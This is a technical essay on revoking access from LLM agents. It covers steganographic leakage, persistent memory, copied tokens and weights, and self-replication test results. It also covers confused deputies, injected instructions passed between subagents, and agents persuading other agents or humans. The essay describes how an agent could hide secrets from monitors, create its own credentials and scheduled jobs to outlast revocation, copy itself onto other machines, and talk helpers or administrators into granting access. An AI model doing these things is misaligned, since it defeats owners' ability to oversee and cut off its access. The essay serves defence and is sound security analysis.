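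The amount of hidden information a text can carry is limited by its entropy, a measure of how much free choice the model has in writing it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some methods come close to this limit if nobody alters the text in transit. The method in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) hides one text in another with the same number of tokens.

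The number of tokens needed to carry a 256-bit key is 256 divided by the bits per token. Bits per token vary with the model, the subject and how natural the text has to look, so the rates in this table are assumed, not measured. The last column assumes three words for every four tokens.

| Assumed bits per token | Tokens for the key | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,560 | 1,920 |
| 1 | 256 | 190 |
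| 3 | 86 | 65 |

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can encode at most 16.6 bits in each token, so it needs at least 16 tokens to pass on the key. Text that carried that much information per token would be nonsense, because every token in the vocabulary would have to be equally acceptable at every point.

A length limit caps how much information each message can carry. At one bit per token, a 100-token summary carries at most 100 bits, but three such summaries can carry the whole key. The owner therefore has to limit the total length of everything the agent sends while it knows the secret. Short secrets are harder to protect this way. At the same rate, a ten-token sentence can carry the settlement figure from the bill example, which takes only ten bits.

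A second model can paraphrase the agent's text before it leaves. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that this can destroy a hidden message while keeping the apparent meaning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), the paraphrasing model has instructions to keep every fact and degree of doubt but to choose its own words, sentence breaks and punctuation. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that messages carried by patterns of reasoning survive paraphrasing better than messages carried by words, although a paraphrasing model designed for such patterns removed much of the channel.

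Paraphrasing and length limits work better together. Suppose rewriting leaves the receiver with the wrong value for 40% of the bits. Each bit sent would deliver only about 0.03 bits of information, by the capacity formula for noisy channels. At one bit per token, sending the key would take about 8,800 tokens instead of 256, which a limit on total length could rule out. Sending the ten-bit settlement figure would still take only about 340 tokens.

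Rewriting has to preserve the facts, so an agent can still pass on secrets by choosing which facts to include. If the summary has ten optional details, the agent can encode ten bits by including or omitting each one, and a faithful paraphrase keeps them. The owner can prevent this by specifying exactly which details the summary must contain, much as Lampson's customer works out the bill. The rewriting model reads the summary, so under Lampson's transitivity rule the owner has to trust or confine it too.

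### Memory that outlasts the task

Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. Many agents break this rule by design, because they save notes to help with later work.

Suppose the office agent summarises the contract on Monday and saves a note with the settlement figure. The owner then cancels the task, and every service removes the agent's access to the contract. On Tuesday, a colleague asks the same agent to comment on some code. The agent reads its notes and mentions the figure in a comment. The grants were correct on both days, and the agent never opened the contract after losing access.

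DelegateGuard treats writing to memory as sending data to a sink, and its design requires data to keep its label when an agent reads it back. In one set of tests, a second agent read what the first had saved in shared memory but gained no new way to send the secret out, because it had no sink that its parent lacked. That protection holds within one task. Tuesday's task has its own first grant, with the repository among its sinks, so only the label on the note can stop the leak. If the agent rewrites the note in its own words and the new version loses the label, the secret can reach the repository.

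The simplest remedy is to erase the agent's memory after each task, much as Storage Capsules restored a snapshot of the whole machine, but the agent then also loses anything useful it learned. A less drastic remedy is to keep a separate memory for each owner, much as KeyKOS gave each customer a separate copy of a program. This doesn't help when the same owner asks for both a confidential summary and a public comment, because both tasks use the same memory.

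Keeping the labels on the notes brings back label creep. An agent that reads all its notes at the start of each task takes on all their restrictions, so one note about the contract can stop it from commenting on code for months. To avoid this, the harness can load only the notes that everyone with access to the task's output is allowed to read, before the model sees any of them. For a comment in the repository, it would leave out the note about the contract.

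## Does revocation still work if an agent copies itself or its keys?

The harness can filter the notes it loads, but not a second copy that the agent saved elsewhere. An agent may also copy its credentials, the program it runs in, or even the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). How much the owner can still revoke depends on which of these have left the owner's systems.

### Four things an agent can copy

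| Copied item | What the copy can do once the owner has withdrawn the office agent's access |
|---|---|
| A credential | Everything it allowed before, unless the services reject the credential itself |
| Notes and context | Inform any agent or person who reads them, and give access if they contain a working credential |
| The running program, with its settings and files | Start again elsewhere and use any working credentials in those files, if it can reach a model |
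| The model's weights | Run without the model's provider, but with no access to the owner's services |

Suppose the office agent pastes its bearer token for the document store into a comment, and a second program picks it up. The owner stops the office agent, wipes its files and disconnects its machine. The second program can still read the contract, because these steps affect only the office agent and the store accepts the token from anyone. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) likewise notes that a service can't distinguish a thief using a stolen token from the rightful client.

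The owner should instead have the document store reject the token. This disables every copy at once, much as changing an object's version number disables every old capability for it. The owner also has to cancel any refresh token, and services that check tokens offline will keep accepting copies until the token expires.

A token can also name the one service it is for. The Model Context Protocol requires this, according to *Delegation Without Trust*, so a token copied from one server doesn't work at another. But the same paper cites a survey by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live servers using the protocol offered tools with no authentication. A copy of the agent needs no credential to use those tools, so the owner has nothing to revoke.

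Notes can be useful to a copy even if they contain no credentials. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes platforms that keep a lasting workspace and load files from it straight into the model's context. A copied file can therefore influence an agent that had no part in the original task. At Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could install themselves on cheap devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Later copies, which could read notes left by earlier ones, succeeded up to 84% of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

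### Tying a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define the main OAuth version of a key-bound token, called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". It uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. For the office agent it works as follows:

1. The agent's harness creates the two keys and keeps the private one.
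2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it sends a proof. This is a short signed message that contains the public key, the address of the request, the time and a number that it uses only once.
3. The server checks the signature and writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
4. For each call to the document store, the harness signs a new proof, which also covers the token.
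5. The store checks that the proof is recent, matches this request and comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token.

Someone who finds the token in a comment can't carry out step 4. Stealing an old proof along with the token helps very little, because the proof is valid for only one kind of request to one address, and the store can refuse a proof it has already received.

A program that can use the key today could still sign proofs dated next week and send them to a copy elsewhere. To prevent this, the standard lets a service supply an unpredictable value that the next proof must include. The copy then needs someone who has the key to sign a proof at about the time of the call.

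With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds its key when a connection opens. TLS encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In the mutual version, the client also presents a certificate containing its public key and signs part of the opening exchange. The token contains the certificate's fingerprint, which the service compares with the certificate on the connection. One signature covers every request on that connection, so an owner who withdraws the certificate also has to make sure that services close open connections or recheck the token on each request.

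Neither method helps much if the private key is in an ordinary file. An agent that can run commands may be able to read the file, and a copy of the whole program will include it anyway. The original and the copy then look identical to every service. The owner can still stop both by having the services reject that public key, but can't stop only one of them.

### Keys the agent can use but not read

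A security chip can create a private key internally and sign messages on request without releasing the key. If the office agent copies its entire disk to another computer, the copy won't include the key.

Software can provide a similar separation. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet, a separate program that holds the keys outside the model's context. The agent can tell the wallet to deal with a service but can't retrieve the keys. Their proposal includes several precautions against an agent that tries to get around this:

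- The wallet sends its proof directly to the service and tells the agent only whether it passed, since the model could copy a proof that appeared in its context.
- It gives the same answer for every refusal, so that an agent can't work out the rules by trial and error.
- It checks whether a credential is still valid before signing.
- Any change to its rules needs confirmation by a separate route, such as a second device.

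Like a caretaker, the wallet gives the owner one switch. When the owner turns it off, the original and every copy that relied on the wallet can no longer make new proofs.

Until then, the agent can still ask for signatures. If an instruction hidden in the contract causes the office agent to try to mail the text to an outsider, a wallet that signs whatever it receives will sign that request too. A copy on an outside computer can also use the original as a relay. The copy sends a request to the original, which has the wallet sign it and returns the result. The copy then has authority without permission, like Carol in Miller's example. In both cases, the signature identifies the key but not who wanted the action.

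The key holder therefore has to check each action against the owner's rules before signing, as a reference monitor does. The table shows what each arrangement stops before the owner revokes anything:

| Where the secret is | Copied token alone | Copy of all the agent's files | Original asks on the copy's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token, no key | Works | Works | Works |
| Key in a file | Fails | Works | Works |
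| Key in a chip | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Separate service that signs anything | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Separate service that checks each action | Fails | Fails | Works for permitted actions |

Even under the last arrangement, a copy can read the contract through the original for as long as the office agent is allowed to read it. Fett and colleagues' standard lists untrusted code running alongside the client as a security concern, and an LLM agent that has read hostile text poses much the same problem.

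### Access the agent creates for itself

Rejecting a token or key ends access that the owner granted, but before that happens an agent can use the access to create more. Suppose the owner had given the office agent full control of the code repository instead of just the right to comment. The agent could then add a new access key to the repository, schedule a nightly job that runs under the repository's own service account, and open an account with an outside storage company, using its access to the owner's mail to confirm the email address.

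On Tuesday, the owner revokes the office agent's access. Cascading revocation starts from the owner's grant and follows the delegations on record, so it finds the helper and cuts it off. It finds none of Monday's additions:

- The repository has the new key on its list of valid keys, with no link to the token that the agent used to add it.
- The nightly job runs with the service account's permissions, which the owner has not touched.
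- The storage company has no record of the owner's grant at all.

An unbroken chain of grants should lead from the owner to everyone with access. Each of these additions starts a new chain instead, so removing the old chain leaves the new one in place.

The seL4 kernel avoids this problem for its own capabilities because it creates every one and records where it came from. A repository could likewise label each new key or job with the grant the agent used to create it, then disable everything with the same label together. This is harder across separate companies, which would have to share the labels. The owner can also withhold the right to create credentials, or require the agent to ask a broker that creates and keeps the key.

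When services don't record these links, the owner can fall back on an inventory of every key, account and scheduled job. For each one, it should state who created it, under which grant, for what purpose and how to switch it off. Comparing the inventory from before the task with one from afterwards reveals what is new. The order of the clean-up matters:

1. Remove the right to create credentials from the office agent and from everything it may have created.
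2. List all keys, accounts and jobs on every service.
3. Disable the new ones that have no accepted reason to exist, and anything that they created in turn.
4. List everything again, and repeat until nothing unexplained appears.

Without the first step, the nightly job could add another key just after the owner finished the list. Redell saw the same problem with searching memory for copied capabilities.

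An inventory covers only services that report to the owner, so it would miss the storage account unless the owner noticed the confirmation email. It may also lead the owner to delete a job that colleagues depend on, which is a good reason to record each entry's purpose.

An agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it. In tests of self-replication in 2026, agents broke into servers and used login details they found there. Those details would still work after the agent's owner revoked every grant, although the servers' owners could change them.

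### How well do current models replicate?

Early tests separately measured the skills an agent would need to copy itself. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, included passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running.

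Newer tests require models to carry out the whole self-replication sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. The success rates exclude runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Working copies | Success rate | Refusals |
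|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 of 59 |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B instead, because they had no access to their own weights, which stay with their developers. Their results show how well a strong model can copy another model, but not that it could escape from its developer's servers. The newest of the Claude and GPT models came out in March 2026, and Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

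A copy could also make further copies. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before Air and colleagues stopped it. In a separate series, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. At 9%, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one more, so a defender who isolates it quickly has a good chance of ending the chain.

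The targets were easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defensive software and a graphics processor large enough for the model, and the prompt gave the server's address. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a more varied network of 33 isolated machines, all with common vulnerabilities. In 15 seven-day runs, a self-copying program built around an open-weight model reached an average of 20.4 machines. Machines too small to run the model sent their queries to infected machines that could run it.

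Zhou and Freeman studied weaker hardware, using a simulated network of eight Android devices. Nolan reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that a model with 26 billion parameters, running across 15 television boxes, produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token message takes more than 21 minutes.

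Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without a login. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a forecast for ordinary home networks. Saxton notes that the researchers themselves called the results an upper bound. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Tests in which researchers tell a model to replicate can't show whether it would do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. Air and colleagues point to experiments in which models did try to copy their weights, but mostly after researchers had set up a specific trigger, such as telling a model it would be replaced.

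### Copies on computers the owner does not control

The owner's access system can no longer control a copy once the copy has a model to run, is on a computer the owner can't switch off, and no longer needs the owner's services. The successful copies in Air and colleagues' study met the first condition, since each ran its own model.

Keeping the weights from leaving only partly prevents an agent from copying itself. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take thousands of years to send through a covert channel at one bit a second, but about 16 minutes over an ordinary connection at one gigabit a second. If the model is open, the agent can download the weights instead of moving them, as it chose to do from the public site Hugging Face in some of Air and colleagues' runs. It then only has to send out the harness, the notes and the credentials, which are far smaller.

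Some of an escaped copy's powers remain revocable, though often by someone other than the owner:

| What the copy uses | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|
| The owner's documents, mail and repository | The owner, by having the services reject the credentials |
| A model on a provider's servers | The provider, by closing the account that the copy uses |
| Rented computers, outside email and payment accounts | The companies that supply them |
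| Network connections to new targets | Whoever runs the network |
| A computer that it has broken into | That computer's owner, after finding the copy |

The second row matters for the most capable closed models. A copied harness that still calls one over the internet stops working when the provider cuts it off, unless it can switch to another model. A copy that runs its own weights does not depend on a provider. Guan and colleagues point out that no provider can revoke their program's access to its model, and that removing any one machine does not stop the rest.

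Defenders can still slow or stop the spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that revoking credentials, isolating infected machines, dividing the network and fixing security flaws cut the routes to new machines. These measures don't remove a copy already running somewhere the defenders don't know about.

Responding quickly matters more when an agent copies itself than when an ordinary token leaks. Rejecting a token stops every copy of it at once, but stopping copies of an agent on other people's computers may require each owner to act. Zhou and Freeman estimated that copies on cheap devices would take days to double in number. If they doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten in ten days, the median time companies took to detect an intrusion in a 2024 report cited by Air and colleagues.

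## Can an agent that has lost its access get others to act for it?

An agent whose credentials no longer work can still act through a program or person that has access and will do what it asks. It doesn't need to copy anything. Suppose the owner removes the office agent's access to the contract, but a payments agent in the same company can still read it. The office agent asks the payments agent for the settlement figure. The payments agent may answer because that is its job, because it doesn't notice whose access it is using, or because the office agent gives it a convincing reason.

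### A willing helper

Miller and Shapiro call a program that uses its access on another's behalf a proxy. If the two programs can exchange messages, no rule about who may use what can stop the proxy from doing this without also blocking its own work. Suppose the payments agent reads the contract twice, once to prepare a payment and once because the office agent asked. The document store receives the same request both times, so a rule that depends only on the agent, the file and the operation must either allow both reads or refuse both.

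Once the payments agent has the text, it can put the figure in an ordinary message. Labels on the data don't reliably prevent this, because any message they allow can carry a hidden figure.

The direction in which messages can travel limits what the office agent can gain. If it can send but not receive, it can ask for a payment but can't learn the figure. If it can receive but not send, it learns only what the payments agent sends unasked. On a single machine, a data diode can enforce a one-way link.

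Miller points out that between machines that don't trust each other, a program can send even its identity over an ordinary link. Such machines recognise each other by private keys or other secrets, which a program can send like any other data. A system called Client Utility avoided this by tying each capability to the connection it arrived on. If a physical wire identifies the sender, a program can't send anyone else the ability to use that wire, but it can still relay their requests.

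### What happens when an owner forbids delegation

Many systems let an owner forbid recipients to pass access on. SPKI, a standard for certificates that grant access, has a "do not delegate" setting, and other systems, such as DelegateGuard, limit the length of a delegation chain. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that such restrictions often make a system less secure.

Karp describes someone who is allowed to query and update a database, but not to delegate those permissions. This person wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. It would be safest to give the program permission only to query, but that counts as delegation. The person might therefore give the program their own credential, which also lets it update the database in their name.

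*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edited, compares sharing a credential to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The friend can get in, but the club can't tell the two of you apart, and you can't shut the friend out without changing your own code. The report calls this impersonation, to distinguish it from delegation. Someone who can't share a credential can instead relay another party's requests, which is slower and also hides who made them.

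The table compares what an owner can do when a second agent gets access in each of these ways:

| How the second agent gets access | Can its access be narrower? | Can the owner cut off that agent alone? | Do the logs show that it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder delegates to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The holder shares a credential | No | No | No |
| The holder relays its requests | Yes, if the holder checks them | Only with the holder's help | No |

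Karp also objects that the person who sets a limit rarely knows how the recipient works. A limit of three steps may suit a company at first but break its service once the company adds a step for a security team to countersign each request. Karp would replace the ban with the request "Please do not delegate", ask people who ignore it to give a reason, and use the logged exceptions to improve the policy.

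This advice draws on years of consulting, and neither Karp nor Bucci and colleagues measured how often people get around a ban. It also assumes that most recipients want to follow the policy. That may be true of employees, but an agent that has read a hostile document may ignore a request to comply. A firm limit has some value here, because a helper that can't delegate or read its own keys has to relay every request itself, so switching it off also stops everyone it was serving. An owner could get most of the benefits of both allowing and banning delegation by permitting it only through a broker, which narrows each grant and records who received it.

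### The case for naming each holder

The opposing view is that a system should tie each right to a named holder and control every transfer. Miller, Yee and Shapiro quote a 1997 paper on Java security by Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten, who called uncontrolled sharing the fundamental flaw of an unmodified capability system. If any two programs that communicate can share capabilities, the owner has to trust every program that receives one to protect it. When programs arrive from all over a network, there is no limit to how many the owner has to trust. Gong made a similar objection in 1989 and proposed capabilities that include a check of the holder's identity.

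Miller, Yee and Shapiro reply that the owner can stop Alice from passing her access on to Bob by never giving her a capability for Bob, since only connected programs can pass capabilities to each other. This is a good answer for programs on one machine, where the owner decides which of them can communicate. It is weaker for an office agent whose job is to send mail, because the agent can reach almost anyone.

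Naming the holder helps if a credential leaks because, as with a key-bound token, a stranger can't use it. But a willing holder can relay another agent's requests just as easily with or without a name on the credential, so the dispute is about theft and record-keeping.

An access-list system attaches a user's name to every action, so an administrator can see whom to suspend. Critics of capability systems rightly pointed out that a basic capability leaves no such record. Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledged in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* that nobody had refuted this criticism, and they designed a protocol called Horton to answer it.

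### Horton

Horton puts an intermediary on each side of every connection. The sender's intermediary is a proxy and the receiver's is a stub, and each records who is at the other end. Suppose the office agent wants to give the helper access to the summary in the document store:

1. The office agent sends the helper a message that includes its reference to the summary. The message goes through the office agent's proxy for the helper.
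2. The proxy asks the document store to create a stub for the helper.
3. The store creates the stub and tags it with the helper's identity. It will hold the helper responsible for every request that arrives there.
4. The store wraps the new stub so that only the helper can open it, and returns the package to the office agent, which sends it on with the message.
5. The helper opens the package and creates its own proxy for the store, tagged with the store's identity. If the service is bad, the helper knows whom to blame.

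The wrapping has to prevent two kinds of fraud. If the office agent could open the package, it could send requests through the helper's stub, and the store would blame the helper for them. If the office agent could substitute its own package, the helper would blame the store for whatever the fake stub did.

Sealing the stub so that only the helper can open it prevents the first fraud but not the second, because anyone can seal a package for the helper. The real package therefore contains a function that the helper calls to request the stub, passing it a sealed box that only the store can open. The store opens the box and uses its contents to deliver the stub, which an impostor could not do.

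If the helper misuses the summary, the store can switch off the helper's stub and leave the office agent's alone. The store first needs some reason to believe that the helper is independent, since the office agent could have invented the helper as a second name for itself. Horton also assumes that the office agent already has trustworthy connections to the helper and the store, and it does not explain how to set up those initial connections.

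Horton doesn't require the office agent to share access this way. The office agent could instead lend the helper its stub or relay the helper's requests. But the store would then blame the office agent for everything the helper did, so the office agent has a reason to make the introduction openly.

Horton's published code leaves cascading revocation to the store. The helper's new stub leads straight to the summary, not through the office agent's stub, so switching off the office agent would not cut off the helper. To cut off both agents, the store has to record who introduced whom. Miller and colleagues mark the place in the code where it can do so.

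Blame is also a weaker deterrent for LLM agents than for people. Bucci and colleagues question whether an LLM agent would care about being fired, and argue that an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be the responsible party. The record has to identify whoever gave the agent its task, or the provider of the agent or model. Blame also comes after the harm, which can't always be undone. In Miller and colleagues' example, a wiki can let strangers edit pages because it can restore the old versions and suspend anyone who abuses them, but a company can't make a settlement figure secret again after it leaks.

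### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The payments agent may also help without realising that it is doing anything unusual. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened to a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true", with only inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. It kept statistics there in a file called STAT, so the administrators had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name BILL. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

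The obvious repairs all failed:

- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files there.
- It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and every new one would require another change to the compiler.

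Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own access and the user's. This would have saved the bills. But some programs soon needed to choose between more than two sources of access, and the system also protected things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having access from two sources and no way to say which one it meant to use. The user supplied a name, and the compiler supplied the power to write to whatever had that name. With capabilities, the user has to supply both:

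```
By name:
    user calls      compile(program, "BILL")
    compiler opens  "BILL" under its own licence
    result          the bills are gone

By capability:
    user calls      compile(program, output)
    compiler writes to output
    result          the user can only pass a file
                    that the user may already write to
```

The compiler keeps a separate capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. It doesn't need a list of sensitive files, because a user without a capability for BILL can't refer to that file.

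A careless program can still reintroduce the error. Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare capabilities to keys and warn that a program can be tricked in the same way if it tries every key it has until one opens the door. Bucci and colleagues add that one permission covering many files brings the problem back, because each request must then name the file separately. They advise deriving a permission for the one file and using that. In *Confused deputy*, Karp and Miller (2026) discussed whether anyone had formally proved that capabilities make it possible to build a deputy nobody can confuse. Miller described the argument in the 2003 paper as precise but not formal.

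### What agent frameworks check

LLM agents usually work the way Hardy's compiler did. The model supplies names and values, and the harness supplies the access. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether popular software for building agents checks those values before acting on them. The audit covered specific versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe.

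| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the values have the right form | Whether the owner allows these particular values |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | The same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the limits of the access key | Amounts, customers and web addresses for each payment |

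All three limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed. For example, checking a value's format can show that it is an account number, but not that the account belongs to an attacker. Developers can add a human approval step to LangChain or LlamaIndex, but have to build it in themselves.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output with an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, and a similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex. Neither demonstration used a real service. The Stripe finding comes only from reading the public code, and Stripe's own servers may run further checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as design gaps that developers have to fill, not as software flaws in the usual sense.

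Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the operator wrote and the model can't change. It checks in turn that the tool is on the list, that restricted values such as account numbers are approved, that any amount is within a limit, and, where the rules require it, that the call carries a trusted marker to guard against accidental repeats. It refuses anything else, including calls that cause an error. ScopeGate blocked the payout change, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 unauthorised calls by a model that learned from each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test. An earlier version let through an amount that was "not a number", because comparing that value with the limit didn't trigger a refusal.

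Fixed lists work well for payout accounts, which an operator can verify in advance. They help less with emails, where the harmful part may be a sentence nobody could have listed. ScopeGate's published procedure also does not trace who prompted a call. If the office agent has lost the right to order payments but persuades the payments agent to pay an approved supplier, the payment goes through because every value in the call is acceptable.

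*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting a deputy to the access shared by everyone in the chain of delegators. If the system traced the request back to the office agent, it would refuse to read the contract, because the office agent no longer has access. This limit would also stop a willing proxy, unless the proxy could hide where the request came from.

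But the rule also prevents useful services if it is applied strictly. Hardy's compiler had to write to STAT because its users couldn't, and a rule that allowed only the access they shared with the compiler would have blocked the statistics along with the attack. A practical system needs exceptions for such services, and an attacker will look for requests that fit them.

### Instructions that gain rank

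An LLM agent can also mistake who gave an instruction. Many harnesses rank the text a model reads, so that an instruction from the user takes priority over text from a file. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes an attack on this ranking in systems where a main agent can pass work to subagents, as in Codex and Claude Code. The main agent reads a hostile command in a code repository and includes it in a task for a subagent. The subagent receives the command as an instruction from its user, although it came from a file that a stranger wrote.

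This resembles the compiler's mistake, because the subagent can't tell the owner's requests from the stranger's. Passing capabilities with the task doesn't help if the main agent has been misled and passes its own. The harness would have to record, outside the model, where each part of the task came from, and apply the lower rank when the text reaches the subagent.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subagents typically follow instructions from the agent above them without an independent check. A hijacked agent can therefore pass on an attack through its normal messages, even if the attacker has no access to the connections between agents. In one experiment the survey describes, a single manipulated image spread this way from one agent to more than a million others.

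### Agents that obey other agents

Capabilities cannot stop an agent from being persuaded to help. When a request arrives with its own capability, the helper can tell the requester's access from its own, but it still has to decide whether to use its own. The office agent could openly write to the payments agent that it has lost access to the contract, that a client is waiting, and that a copy would be a great help. If the payments agent agrees, it knows who asked and that it is using its own access, and the document store receives a valid request from an agent with permission.

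In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat requests from other agents differently. They gave 18 models from 2024 and 2025 access to a command line and tried to make them run a harmful program. The instruction came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. They used six versions of the instruction, tried each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program even once.

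| Source of the instruction | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 |
| Document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 ran the program when the command came from the user or another agent, but not when it came from the document. Llama 4 ran it only when the command came from another agent. The other agent passed on the command without trying to persuade the models.

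Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security standards to other agents. Their experiment supports this for the three models that had refused elsewhere, but the receiving agent's role was to carry out whatever the first agent sent, so it may have complied because of that role rather than because it trusted another AI. The experiment also counted a model as failing if a single attack succeeded, which hides how often each model refused. The newest model tested dates from July 2025.

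Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, isolated the effect of a persuasive sentence. In the experiment, one agent agrees to help another check a document. The second agent later asks the first to release the document outside the organisation, which the user has not authorised. In one of two versions, the second agent adds that the first has already agreed to help with this work and should follow through. The earlier agreement, the request itself and the permissions are the same in both versions.

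The agent made the unauthorised request in 43.3% of cases without the reminder and 96.7% with it. It still judged the evidence about the document correctly, so it had not lost track of the task. Boots stresses that the results show only that the wording changed the agent's actions, not that the agent felt an obligation.

The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and fictional tasks, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents. But the comparison is well controlled, and other work is consistent with its result. Boots cites Meincke and colleagues (2026), who found that appeals to authority and commitment can make models more willing to comply with objectionable requests. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests of prompt injection, Gemma 3 12B never attempted an unauthorised action when the hidden instruction was crude, but it did attempt one 57.1% of the time when the instruction presented the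 same action as a necessary part of the user's task.

An attacker may also take several messages to build trust. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests this with an attacker that knows a few facts about the user and can contact the agent only through outside messages. The attacker can't change the agent's instructions or tool results, so any harmful payment or disclosure has to be the agent's own decision. This makes the setup closer to a test of persuasion than most prompt injection tests are.

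Boots counted unauthorised requests separately from actions that took effect, because a software check can block a request even after the agent has agreed to make it. Such a check works when the helper lacks permission, but not when the payments agent is allowed to read the contract and has agreed to do so for the wrong reason.

### Asking a person instead

If every agent refuses, the office agent can ask a person. It might tell the lawyer that the owner needs the contract before a meeting, or ask an administrator to restore its access. The administrator's approval would create a new, valid grant that would pass any capability check.

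Language models can be persuasive. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) cites controlled studies, including Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which models outperformed people at targeted persuasion, which uses arguments adapted to a particular person. Salvi and colleagues measured whether people changed their opinions after a debate. Persuading an administrator to grant access is quite a different task, and it could be easier or harder.

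Getting an administrator to grant access can be easier than winning a debate, because the administrator doesn't have to change any belief. A plausible reason and one click are enough, and the request may look like dozens of others that week. The office agent also knows real details about the contract and the people working on it. But an administrator may be held responsible for a bad decision, can phone the owner, and may have a rule to follow, while someone in a debate loses nothing by changing their mind. A model's success in debates is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often it would obtain access.

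People may also approve requests without reading them, which Bucci and colleagues call "May I?" fatigue. In their account, a cautious user gives an agent very few permissions and considers each request for more. Almost all of the requests are reasonable, so the user begins to click "OK" without much thought. Eventually the user grants broad access to stop the interruptions, and one day finds the bank account empty. Bucci and colleagues offer this as a warning and did not measure how often it happens, but relying on approval does have this weakness, because users who keep seeing harmless requests come to think that checking is a waste of time.

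### Making a request for help less useful

The surest protection is to limit what the helper can access and do. If the payments agent can read only the amount and date of each payment, nobody can persuade it to send the whole contract. Bucci and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that can check a bank balance but not spend money. Narrow permissions work whether the helper is willing, confused or persuaded, and they don't depend on recognising a bad request. But they can't protect whatever the helper needs for its own job.

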